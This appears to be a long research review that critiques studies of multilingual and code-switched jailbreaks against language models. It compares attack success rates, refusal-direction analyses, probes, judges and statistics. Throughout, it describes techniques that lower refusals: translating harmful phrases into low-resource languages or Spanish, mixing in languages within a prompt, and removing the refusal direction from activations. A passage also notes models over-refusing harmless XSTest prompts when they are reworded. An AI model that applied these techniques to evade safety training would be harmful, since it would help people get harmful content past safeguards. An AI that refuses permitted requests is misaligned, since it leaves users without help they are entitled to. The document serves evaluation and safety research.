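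Longer switched stretches look less natural. One of the paper's harmless twins is "Write a letter encouraging peace and support toward a specific group or individual". The Japanese version replaces the five words from "encouraging" to "toward" with "励ます平和そしてサポト向かって", a string of dictionary equivalents in English order. A Japanese speaker would put the verb last and spell the word for "support" differently.

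That stretch includes the word "toward" only because the harmful twin spells it "towards". Small, incidental wording choices in the twin can therefore change how much of a prompt switches language, and Ifebi and colleagues don't report the average share that switches.

The benchmark covers 18 languages in four tiers:

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1, high-resource | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
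| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4, low-resource | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

Each request also comes as a full translation, a transliteration into another script, and a translation that has been translated back into English and then translated again. Ifebi and colleagues tested three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse 8B.

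### Code-switching against full translation

With full translation, Llama's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to nearly 80% in Tier 4. Ifebi and colleagues describe code-switching as having moderate to high rates in every tier and a much shallower rise. These are some of their Tier 4 figures:

| Model | Translated, Tier 4 average | Switched, Yoruba | Switched, Zulu | Switched, Guaraní |
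|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | nearly 80% | 82% | 85% | 46% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | about 35% | 62% | 62% | 42% |

They conclude that code-switching "dominates at Tier 4". On Llama, that is wrong for Yoruba and Zulu, where full translation reached 100% and 97%. It is probably wrong for the whole tier too, because Scottish Gaelic and Javanese would have to average about 94% for code-switching to match full translation.

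The statement probably holds for Aya. Even if Scottish Gaelic and Javanese had both scored zero, the code-switched average would be 33%, close to the 35% for full translation. For Qwen, full translation averaged about 55% in Tier 4, but the paper's discussion gives no code-switched rates for comparison. The abstract's claim that code-switching remains effective in the lowest tier is more modest and fits the figures better.

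The shallower rise may simply result from the design. A code-switched prompt has the same English frame in all 18 languages, so less of it varies from one language to the next.

The raw rates also depend a good deal on the setup. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, sent an overlapping set of translated requests to the same Llama model and used the same judge. Their rate for requests entirely in Yoruba was 82.9%, almost the same as the code-switched rate in Minionese.

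The paper's figures for Qwen conflict, so it is harder to tell how much code-switching adds to plain English on that model. Transliterated Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic both scored 0%, which the paper reports as 38 and 44 points below the English rate. That would make the English rate both 38% and 44%, and either is far above the 9.6% that Wang and colleagues measured on Qwen.

The zeros are also odd because both languages already use the Latin alphabet, so transliterating them should change little except the accents. Yet full translations into Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic had scored 75% and 90% on Qwen. An error in preparing the transliterated prompts could explain the difference, and such an error would make code-switching look stronger by comparison.

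### Why an unread word can count as a jailbreak

Ifebi and colleagues used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to decide whether each answer was a refusal. They counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contained nothing harmful.

That rule is especially risky when only the harmful words change language, because the rest of the prompt is a harmless English request. A model that didn't understand the switched word in the letter-writing prompt might write a friendly letter. WildGuard would correctly classify the response as not a refusal, and the study would count it as a jailbreak.

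Small models often fail to understand low-resource languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could work out the goal of a request. They succeeded for 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests across four lower-resource languages. The models gave fewer harmful answers in those languages, mainly because more of their answers failed. They did not refuse more often.

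The inflation could be large. In the results from Cohere Labs Community, only about 4% of the model's answers were harmful, but the Minionese rule would also count the confused answers as successful attacks, raising the rate to 34%.

Guaraní fits this explanation less well. The models probably know it no better than Yoruba, so if failure to understand the words were the main cause, code-switched Guaraní should have rates about as high. Its rates are instead 20 points lower on Aya and 36 points lower on Llama. Failure to understand is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though the paper does not measure how much it contributes.

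Ifebi and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, but their filter checked only language, length and character encoding, not relevance. It accepted answers that a program called langdetect identified as English or the target language. Langdetect does not recognise any of the five Tier 4 languages, yet nearly all the answers passed, so most Tier 4 answers were probably in English, or at least were classified as English. An English answer to a Yoruba prompt may help with the request, but it may also just translate the text or comment on it.

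They also compared WildGuard's labels with human judgements on a random sample and found complete agreement. This supports the refusal labels, but it doesn't show how many of the other answers were harmful.

The harmless twins could have helped check whether a model understood the switched words. If it gives much the same answer to a code-switched request and to its harmless twin, it probably missed the words that distinguish them. Asking the model to translate the switched words into English would test this more directly.

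### How a model can register harm and still answer

As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction in this space that controls refusal. Chat models stopped refusing most harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction from the activations, and refused harmless requests when they added it.

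Ifebi and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from English prompts. They averaged the activations for prompts the model refused, subtracted the average for prompts it answered, and scaled the result to a length of one:

r = (mean of h for refused prompts − mean of h for answered prompts) / length of that difference

Here h is the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. They then treated refusal as a threshold decision, in which the model refuses prompt x if

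r · h(x) > τ

The dot product r · h(x) measures how far the activation extends along the refusal direction, and τ is the threshold.

To find out whether the model registers harm, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations. A logistic probe estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h(x) + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights can point in a different direction from r, so a prompt can look clearly harmful to the probe and still fall short of the threshold for refusal. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation.

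A made-up example with only two dimensions shows how it works. Suppose refused English prompts average (3, 1) and answered ones average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0), and only the first number matters for refusal. Let the threshold be 2:

| Prompt | Activation | Value along refusal direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (2.6, 1) | 2.6 | Refuses |
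| Harmful, Swahili | (1.3, 4) | 1.3 | Answers |
| Harmless, Swahili | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | Answers |

A probe can easily tell the two Swahili prompts apart by their second number, but the model answers both.

Separate evidence supports the idea that harm and refusal have different directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction after the formatting tokens that end the prompt. They then appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and added one direction at a time. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally did not.

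In Minionese, the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts well in Tiers 1 to 3. Their AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. Guessing would give 0.5. In Tier 3, the AUC stayed high even where the models answered many harmful requests, as subthreshold activation predicts. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to 0.5 in the late layers, and Ifebi and colleagues infer that the harm signal itself had collapsed.

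This is reasonable evidence that models often encode more about harm than their answers suggest. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. The probe might also detect particular words that are common in harmful prompts, rather than harm in general.

The threshold is less convincing. Ifebi and colleagues set τ at 0.95 without explaining why. Along the main refusal direction, harmful and harmless English prompts are 9.7 units apart on Qwen but only 2.8 on Llama, so a threshold of 0.95 cannot mean the same thing for both models.

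Another result fits the theory on only one of the three models. If a weak harm signal caused a weak refusal signal, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. That is the pattern on Qwen, where the correlation across languages is 0.53. On Llama and Aya the correlations are −0.68 and −0.79, so languages with stronger harm signals tended to have weaker refusal signals. Ifebi and colleagues take the weak link between the two signals as evidence that harm and refusal are separate. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a weak harm signal causes a weak refusal signal.

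They also compared the directions their probes used in English with those in other languages. The angles were 40° to 65° in Tier 1 and about 85° to 90° in Tier 4, which they interpret as growing misalignment. However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so the Tier 4 angles may mean only that the probes in those languages picked up mostly noise.

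### The English refusal direction in other languages

All these measurements are correlational, as Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge. A causal test requires changing the activations and checking whether the model's answers change.

Wang and colleagues tested refusal directions in 14 languages. Removing the English direction made models answer far more harmful requests in every language, and directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B stopped it from complying with harmful requests in most languages, but in Yoruba compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. They concluded that languages share the direction, but that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English.

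Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, came closest to testing subthreshold activation. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, but harmful requests scored lower on it there than in the high-resource languages.

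They then added the direction v to the activations in increasing amounts:

h(x) → h(x) + λv

Refusals rose in the low-resource languages but peaked at a larger λ than in the high-resource languages, as expected if there is a shortfall along the direction. Some harmful requests still went through, so the shortfall doesn't explain every failure.

Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba, which seems to conflict with the collapse that Ifebi and colleagues found there. The prompts and the layers measured may explain the difference. Aziz and colleagues compared harmful requests with ordinary harmless instructions, which differ in topic and style, while Minionese compares harmful requests with nearly identical harmless ones. The closer match makes Minionese a harder and better test of whether a model detects the harm itself. Aziz and colleagues also measured the signal in the middle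 layers, where removing the direction had the most effect, whereas the collapse in Minionese was in the late layers.

Other results suggest that the refusal direction transfers less fully to languages with very little training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added the English direction to Qwen2.5 14B. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but only from 87.9% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92.0% to 43% in Tajik. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik worked poorly, and Ivanova concludes that they do not reliably affect any language. But removing the Tajik direction did raise compliance in Belarusian, to 71.9%.

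Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They measured how much of the English refusal direction appears in the difference between harmful and safe prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The share was below 10% for most combinations of model and language, and negative for some. Swahili on Llama was the exception, at about 27%. They compared the directions at one fixed layer and did not test whether changing the activations changed the answers, so their results are weaker evidence about what causes refusals than results from the experiments that did.

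A defence based on the English direction also had some success in other languages. In *AnchorRep* (2026), it lowered Mistral 7B's rate of usable harmful answers from 12% to 2% in Spanish and from 5% to 2% in Chinese. Llama 3 8B's rates barely changed, but they were already low. People labelled every answer because automated judges were unreliable on the non-English prompts.

A single threshold at the end of the prompt is probably too simple an explanation of refusal for some models. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Its harmfulness directions in English and the Indian languages were nearly parallel in the middle layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. But the change that produced a refusal came in late layers and was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Adding the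 harmfulness direction once did not produce a refusal, but adding it at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering. At least in this model, refusal seems to depend on what happens during the answer as well as on how the model reads the prompt.

Kinds of refusal may differ too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although adding any of them affected behaviour similarly. Ifebi and colleagues looked for up to five refusal directions and found that only the first worked well across languages.

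All these studies of transfer used prompts written entirely in one language. They make it plausible that a harmful request in Yoruba can fall short of the refusal threshold, but not that an English sentence with a few Yoruba words falls short of it for the same reason.

### Language identification as an explanation

Ifebi and colleagues propose a different mechanism for code-switching. They say it disrupts how a model identifies a prompt's language, largely independently of how well the model represents the harm. They present this as a finding in the introduction and discussion, but in the appendix they call it a hypothesis and leave direct verification to future work.

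The main analyses of harm and refusal all use fully translated prompts. The only support for the language-identification claim is that the success of code-switching varied less between tiers, which the shared English frame could explain. How success was measured could also contribute, because a model may miss a switched word in any language it reads poorly.

As a first test, Ifebi and colleagues could have used their existing prompts to compare how far each code-switched request, its English original and its full translation extended along the refusal direction. If the code-switched requests fell below the threshold, subthreshold activation might explain their success without a separate mechanism. If they stayed above it and the model still answered, something else would have to be involved.

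Testing language identification requires a different kind of probe, like the one Kompella and Mahajan trained to identify which of six languages a prompt was in. It was right 99.6% of the time at the first layer tested, 40% in the middle of the network and 96% at the end. Running such a probe on code-switched prompts would show whether the model represents language less clearly, and whether that predicts which requests it answers. Copying activations from an English prompt into a code-switched one could then test whether the less clear representation causes the model to answer.

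Their results give some reason for doubt. In Sarvam-30B, harm became easy to detect in the same layers where language was hardest to identify. A model may therefore not need a clear representation of the language to recognise a harmful request, although it might still need one to refuse it.

Cohere Labs Community are investigating a similar idea. In a preliminary experiment with a single prompt, their model handled Hindi and English in Latin letters fairly smoothly, but its attention patterns broke down when they introduced a Chinese character. They call the link between language identification and refusal a hypothesis that needs testing on more prompts and models. A single prompt also cannot separate the effect of a new language from that of a new script.

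## Controlled comparisons with Chinese and Spanish, 2026

Minionese counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a jailbreak, but two later studies led by Yongxi Zhou, of Northeastern University, measured refusal and unsafe compliance separately. The first, published in August 2026, mixed English with Chinese, and the second, published that October, added Spanish.

In both studies, the researchers fixed the wording of every prompt in advance and sent the same text to every model. A model that has to translate a harmful request before answering may refuse or soften it, so the result then depends on more than the model's safety training. The main judges also came from companies whose models the researchers did not test. In CSRT, by contrast, GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers.

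### Five versions of 370 requests

The August study used 370 requests from AdvBench and from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that also covers copyright violations and misinformation. Each request had five versions. The first three were the English original, a full Chinese translation, and an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese, so that "Explain how to repair a bicycle" would become "Explain how to repair 自行车". Zhou and colleagues made the fourth, a paraphrase, by machine-translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese, and back. For the fifth, DeepSeek-V3 turned the request into an indirect or hypothetical question.

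They ran five models at temperature 0, with answers of at most 256 tokens, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge. These are the rates of unsafe compliance:

| Model | English | English with Chinese noun phrases | Chinese | Highest of the five versions | Unsafe in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
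| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 19.2% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Mixing in Chinese noun phrases did not make these models less safe overall. It changed the rate of unsafe responses by at most 1.1 points on four of them and more than halved it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study also tested plain Chinese prompts, a single-language baseline that the Hindi–English studies lacked. The mixed prompts had the same rate as plain Chinese on Gemini 2.5 Flash and a lower rate on the other four models.

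Zhou and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which considers only requests whose result changed between two versions, to decide which differences were larger than chance would explain. On GPT-4o mini, 24 requests got an unsafe answer in Chinese but not in English, and 2 got one in English but not in Chinese. If the language made no difference, each of those 26 requests would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 95,000 tries.

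With 20 comparisons of this kind, four for each model, about one would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Holm's correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. A result must still be below 0.05 to count. Six of the 20 differences remained significant after the correction. Five were falls in unsafe compliance, including the one for mixed prompts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the only rise was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese.

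The 14 other comparisons don't rule out an effect of wording. Typically only 26 requests changed outcome, and the test could reliably detect an effect only if about 78% or more of those changes went in the same direction. That corresponds to a difference of roughly 4 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a rise of 2 points.

### Why trying every version finds more harm

The last column of the table shows what Zhou and colleagues call the union, the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the five versions. It is higher than any single version's rate because different requests failed in different versions. For example, if two out of ten requests fail only in English, one only in the mixture and one only in Chinese, no version has a failure rate above 20%, but an attacker who tries every version succeeds with 40% of the requests.

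The union can never be lower than the worst single version and will almost always be higher, so the size of the gap is more informative. It ranged from 3.3 points on GPT-4o mini to 12.9 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If failures in the five versions had been independent, the unions would have been 26% to 58%, about twice the observed 12% to 28%, so to a large extent the same requests failed in different versions.

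Some of the gap could be due to randomness, since five attempts give a model five chances to produce an unsafe answer. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues sent the English originals five times each to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's wording changed in 98% of the repeats, but the safety label never did. Repetition alone produced new unsafe answers for 0 of 370 requests (95% confidence interval up to 1.0%), while changing the version produced them for 9.2% of requests on GPT-4o mini and 6.2% on DeepSeek.

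This is good evidence that the wording matters on those two models at temperature 0. The noise floor was not measured on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the gap was largest, or at the higher temperatures that many applications use. Only the English originals were repeated, and answers to an odd mixed-language sentence might vary more.

Mixing languages explains only some of the requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one version. On GPT-4o mini, 34 requests drew a safe answer in English but an unsafe one in another version, and the full Chinese translation accounts for 24 of them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, there were 48 such requests, and the mixed version can account for at most half of them because it drew only 24 unsafe answers in total.

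Rewording also made the models refuse some harmless requests. They answered 6% to 18% of 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, in English but refused them in some other version. The comparable range for newly unsafe answers to harmful requests was 5.4% to 13.0%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts cover different topics, but it suggests that rewording makes refusals less predictable for both harmless and harmful requests, rather than simply weakening safety training.

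### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the limit on answer length

The large fall on Gemini 2.5 Pro needs careful interpretation because the model also refused less often, and at least 30% of its answers to the mixed prompts neither refused nor helped. The same was true of at least 33.6% of its answers to the Chinese prompts and 31.1% of its answers to the indirect ones. For the other four models, the corresponding minimum for mixed prompts was 3.5% to 8.1%.

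One possible cause is the model's reasoning before it answers. According to Google's developer documentation page *Thinking*, users cannot turn this reasoning off on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by default it can take up to 8,192 tokens. If reasoning counts towards the output limit, a cap of 256 tokens could leave only a fragment of an answer, or nothing. In a forum post titled *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a developer shows the model returning an empty answer under a limit of 100 tokens.

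An empty answer contains neither a refusal nor any harm, so truncation would lower both rates, and both fell. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the cap may have cut off long answers before they became harmful. They don't report how much reasoning they allowed or how many answers were empty, so this explanation remains untested. Until someone reruns the prompts with a higher limit, the fall is weak evidence that mixing languages made Gemini 2.5 Pro safer.

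### Switching the asking phrase or the harmful phrase

In the October study, Zhou and colleagues divided each request into an asking phrase, a harmful phrase and the English words that connect them. In the harmless sentence "Write a guide on how to repair a bicycle", the asking phrase is "Write a guide", and "repair a bicycle" takes the place of the harmful phrase. Translating only the asking phrase into Spanish gives "Escribe una guía on how to repair a bicycle", and translating only the other phrase gives "Write a guide on how to reparar una bicicleta". Each phrase can be in English, Spanish or Chinese, so each request has nine versions.

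They sampled 300 of the August requests and kept the 245 for which at least two of three annotators agreed on where the phrases began and ended. Automatic checks, mainly of whether each version preserved the request's intent, reduced these to 190.

The planned experiment covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. After seeing the results, Zhou and colleagues added GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Small 4. All four ran with reasoning turned off and a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the main judge was Claude Haiku 5.5. These are the rates of unsafe compliance:

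| Phrase switched | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all English) | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Asking phrase, Spanish | 3.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| Harmful phrase, Spanish | 9.6% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 22.6% |
| Both, Spanish | 10.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| Asking phrase, Chinese | 5.3% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Harmful phrase, Chinese | 9.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 19.5% |
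| Both, Chinese | 11.1% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 23.7% |

Translating the harmful phrase accounts for most of the effect in Spanish. On Gemini and Mistral, putting only the asking phrase into Spanish added half a point to the English rate, while putting only the harmful phrase into Spanish doubled or tripled it. Switching both phrases had about the same effect as switching the harmful phrase alone. GPT-5.4 mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every version, which left almost nothing to compare.

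Adding a third language made almost no difference. When one phrase was in Spanish and the other in Chinese, Gemini's average rate was 10.6%, the same as the average for the two versions with both phrases in one foreign language. Mistral's average was 21.9%, compared with 22.7%. Yoo and colleagues found that attack success kept rising as languages were added, up to ten, but their comparison also changed how much of the sentence was in English, whereas the October study kept the connecting words in English.

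### Which differences survive correction

Zhou and colleagues had chosen refusal as their main outcome in advance, because judges in a pilot agreed on it much more often than on unsafe compliance. Their main comparison was between two mixed versions of the same request, one with the foreign language in the harmful phrase and the other with it in the asking phrase. This table gives the change, in percentage points, from moving the foreign language to the harmful phrase:

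| Model and language | Refusal | Corrected p-value | Unsafe compliance | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Spanish | −5.3 | 0.065 | +5.9 | 0.037 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Chinese | −5.3 | 0.065 | +3.7 | 0.196 |
| DeepSeek, Spanish | −5.3 | 0.065 | +4.7 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | +0.5 | 1.000 | 0.0 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Small 4, Spanish | −13.7 | below 0.001 | +11.1 | below 0.001 |
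| Mistral Small 4, Chinese | −2.6 | 0.473 | +0.5 | 1.000 |

None of the planned refusal comparisons is statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For Gemini in Spanish, 14 requests were refused in only one of the two conditions, 12 in one and 2 in the other, which gives a p-value of 0.013. This was the second smallest p-value among the six planned tests, so Holm's method multiplies it by five, giving 0.065.

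Two of the planned differences in unsafe compliance, both in Spanish, remain significant after correction for multiple tests, but unsafe compliance was the secondary outcome and each outcome was corrected separately. Mistral's Spanish result on refusal is much stronger, with 28 requests differing in one direction and 2 in the other. It remains significant even when the correction covers twelve tests across all four models. It is still exploratory, because Zhou and colleagues added Mistral after seeing the first results.

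Comparing a translated harmful phrase with the same phrase in English is a better test of whether mixing weakens safety than comparing two mixtures. Switching the harmful phrase from English lowered refusals on Gemini by 6.7 points in Spanish and 8.3 in Chinese, and on DeepSeek by 6.3 points in Spanish, averaged over the three languages of the asking phrase. All three results remain statistically significant after correction for 46 tests. DeepSeek's 1.4-point fall in Chinese could easily be chance, and switching the asking phrase had no detectable effect on either model.

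The planned part of the experiment therefore gives fairly strong evidence that writing the harmful phrase in a foreign language reduces refusals, and weaker evidence that it does so more than writing the asking phrase in a foreign language. The rise in usable harm is modest in absolute terms. For DeepSeek in Spanish, it is 15 more requests out of 190.

### The amount of translated text

Across the 190 requests, the Chinese translation of the harmful phrase averaged 14.3 characters and that of the asking phrase 6.1. Translating the harmful phrase instead of the asking phrase therefore more than doubled the amount of Chinese text, and the larger effect could come from that increase rather than from which phrase was translated.

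A rough calculation shows that a length effect is plausible for Chinese. If only length mattered, switching the asking phrase to Chinese should have about 43% of the effect of switching the harmful phrase. On Gemini, switching the harmful phrase raised the rate of unsafe compliance 5.9 points above the English rate. The expected increase for the asking phrase was therefore about 2.5 points, and the actual increase was 2.1. On DeepSeek and Mistral, switching the asking phrase added about as much as switching the harmful phrase, even though the asking phrase is shorter. Neither length nor harmful meaning explains that result very well.

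Length seems a poorer explanation for the Spanish results on Gemini and Mistral, where the asking phrase added only half a point. But Zhou and colleagues give character counts only for Chinese, and the differences are small enough for chance to matter. A better experiment would include long harmless phrases and short harmful ones, so that the amount of translated text did not depend on which phrase was switched.

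Translation quality also differed between the phrases. Zhou and colleagues translated them back into English and found that the asking phrases came back closer to the original, so they split the requests by which phrase was closer after back-translation. For the three planned comparisons that had shown an effect, the differences were still in the same direction in both groups, though the smaller groups had only 43 to 49 requests.

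Failure to understand the prompts doesn't seem to explain the fall in refusals either. In the separate comprehension test, Gemini recovered both phrases correctly from 70.4% of the prompts. Among requests it understood in both versions, moving the foreign language to the harmful phrase still lowered refusals by 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. This check is an advantage over the Minionese work, which had none.

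### How far the judges agree

In the October study, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash rejudged every answer after Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen labelled 228 of Gemini's answers unsafe, compared with Claude's 184, and 149 of DeepSeek's, compared with 118. These included nearly all the answers that Claude had labelled unsafe, so Qwen mostly applied a lower threshold. As a result, changing the judge moved the planned comparisons between versions by no more than 1.1 points.

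Human annotators set a higher bar for usable harm than either judge. In a sample of 185 answers, they found 15 unsafe, while Claude labelled 20 unsafe, including 14 of those 15. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the rates in the October table are somewhat too high. The labels for GPT-5.4 mini are close to useless, because Claude found 5 unsafe answers and Qwen found 19, but they agreed on only one of them.

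The choice of judge also affects measured success rates for other jailbreaks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same answers from two Llama models under an automated English-language attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's were 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

In that experiment, however, which model appeared more vulnerable also depended on the evaluator. HarmBench's classifier rated Llama 2 more vulnerable, largely because it missed Llama 3's harmful answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 more vulnerable because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the difference found with OpenAI's tool was significant after correction.

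Labeling errors tied to a topic should matter less in Zhou and colleagues' studies, because every version contains the same requests. Errors tied to the language of the answer would not cancel out, and the August study checked for them by comparing Claude's labels with a human annotator's. On unsafe compliance, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.92 for answers to English prompts, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed. Agreement was good in all three cases, though perhaps slightly worse outside English, and the sample had only 55 answers to mixed prompts.

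### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Mixing Chinese into English requests did not raise unsafe compliance in the August study but often did in the October study. The studies only partly overlap, because the August study tested neither Spanish nor Mistral, which produced the largest increases in October. On DeepSeek, mixing in Chinese raised the unsafe compliance rate only slightly in both studies, from 18.9% to 19.2% in August and from 2.1% to 3.7% in October. The studies may also have used different versions of DeepSeek.

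The results conflict most clearly for Gemini 2.5 Flash with Chinese. In August, its rate was 15.1% both with and without mixing. In October, switching the harmful phrase raised the rate from 3.2% to 9.1%.

The choice of phrase could well explain this. The August prompts switched only noun phrases and left the verbs in English, while the October prompts switched the whole harmful phrase, usually including the verb. In the bicycle example, the August method gives "repair 自行车" and the October method gives "修理自行车". If English verbs for the harmful action help to trigger a refusal, only the October prompts would remove them.

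The length limit could also have hidden an increase in August. A model that begins by explaining or translating a mixed prompt may not reach any usable detail within 256 tokens, but it has plenty of room within 4,096. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated could change attack success by up to 30% when success meant the absence of certain refusal phrases. They standardised on 512 tokens, twice the August limit. Their refusal-phrase scoring is cruder than a language-model judge, so the effect here could be much smaller.

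A short limit cannot explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash's English rate was nearly five times as high in August as in October, because cutting answers off should lower the rate. The mix of requests is a better explanation. Of the 370 August requests, 53 asked for copyrighted text, and none of these remained among the 190 used in October. Zhou and colleagues had labelled almost all 53 as physical harm. In the sample of 300 for the October study, 44 of the 79 requests labelled physical harm were about copyright.

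A model may supply a passage from a book much more readily than instructions for a weapon, and a general-purpose judge can't easily verify that the passage is genuine. HarmBench uses a separate copyright classifier that checks the output against the protected text. Copyright requests made up 14.3% of the August set, so in the extreme case they could account for nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 15.1% rate. The August study doesn't report separate rates for them, so their actual contribution is unknown.

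The judge also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August to Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Both were given the same instructions, but a stricter or more lenient judge could still change the level considerably.

Zhou and colleagues could separate some of these causes without much new work. They could cut the October answers off at 256 tokens and judge them again to see how much the limit matters. They could also run the August noun-phrase prompts for the same 190 requests, with October's limit and judge, to see the effect of which words were switched.

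### Languages and baselines that remain untested

The October study does not settle whether mixing languages is a more effective jailbreak than full translation, because all nine versions keep an English frame and none is written wholly in Spanish. Switching the harmful phrase into Spanish raised Mistral's rate from 11.1% to 22.6%, but a full Spanish translation might have done the same. The August study did test requests written wholly in Chinese, and mixed prompts had no advantage over them.

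Neither study tried Spanish or Chinese as the matrix language. Many of the prompts are also unlike what bilingual people write. Zhou and colleagues rated the naturalness of their October prompts and excluded only those with the lowest score. Requiring a score of at least 3 would have kept 95% of the single-language prompts but only 44% of those in one of the mixed versions.

The largest gap in these comparisons is the lack of low-resource languages. Chinese and Spanish both have a great deal of training text, while the highest jailbreak rates reported in Minionese were for languages such as Yoruba and Zulu. Measuring unsafe compliance in those languages would show how many of the apparent jailbreaks contained anything usable. It would also require good evidence that the translations kept their meaning and that the models could read them, which is harder to get in Yoruba than in Spanish. Even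 with Spanish and Chinese, Gemini failed to recover one or both phrases from about 30% of the October prompts.

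## Mixed languages in speech and in image requests, 2026

Almost all the experiments so far used typed requests and answers. Many newer models also accept recorded speech directly, and *SpeechJBB* tests spoken harmful requests that mix two languages. It starts from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics.

### Ten language pairs in one synthetic voice

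The researchers translated each request into German, Spanish, French and Italian and had GPT-4o merge the versions two at a time. This gave ten language pairs, four of which included English. Each language supplied 40% to 60% of the words, and English was never the matrix language. "Der train hat today wieder delay" ("the train is late again today") has about these proportions.

A speech synthesiser then read every sentence in the same voice, set to the matrix language, so in the example "train" and "delay" would have a German accent. A native or near-native speaker of all five languages checked the sentences and recordings, and the researchers remade the ones that failed.

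GPT-4.1 sorted the answers from nine models into refusals, deflections (off-topic answers) and jailbreaks. A jailbreak was any on-topic answer that gave some value towards the harmful goal, a lower bar than the usable content that Zhou and colleagues required. These are the jailbreak rates:

| Model | One language | English and another | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
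| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% | 24.0% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
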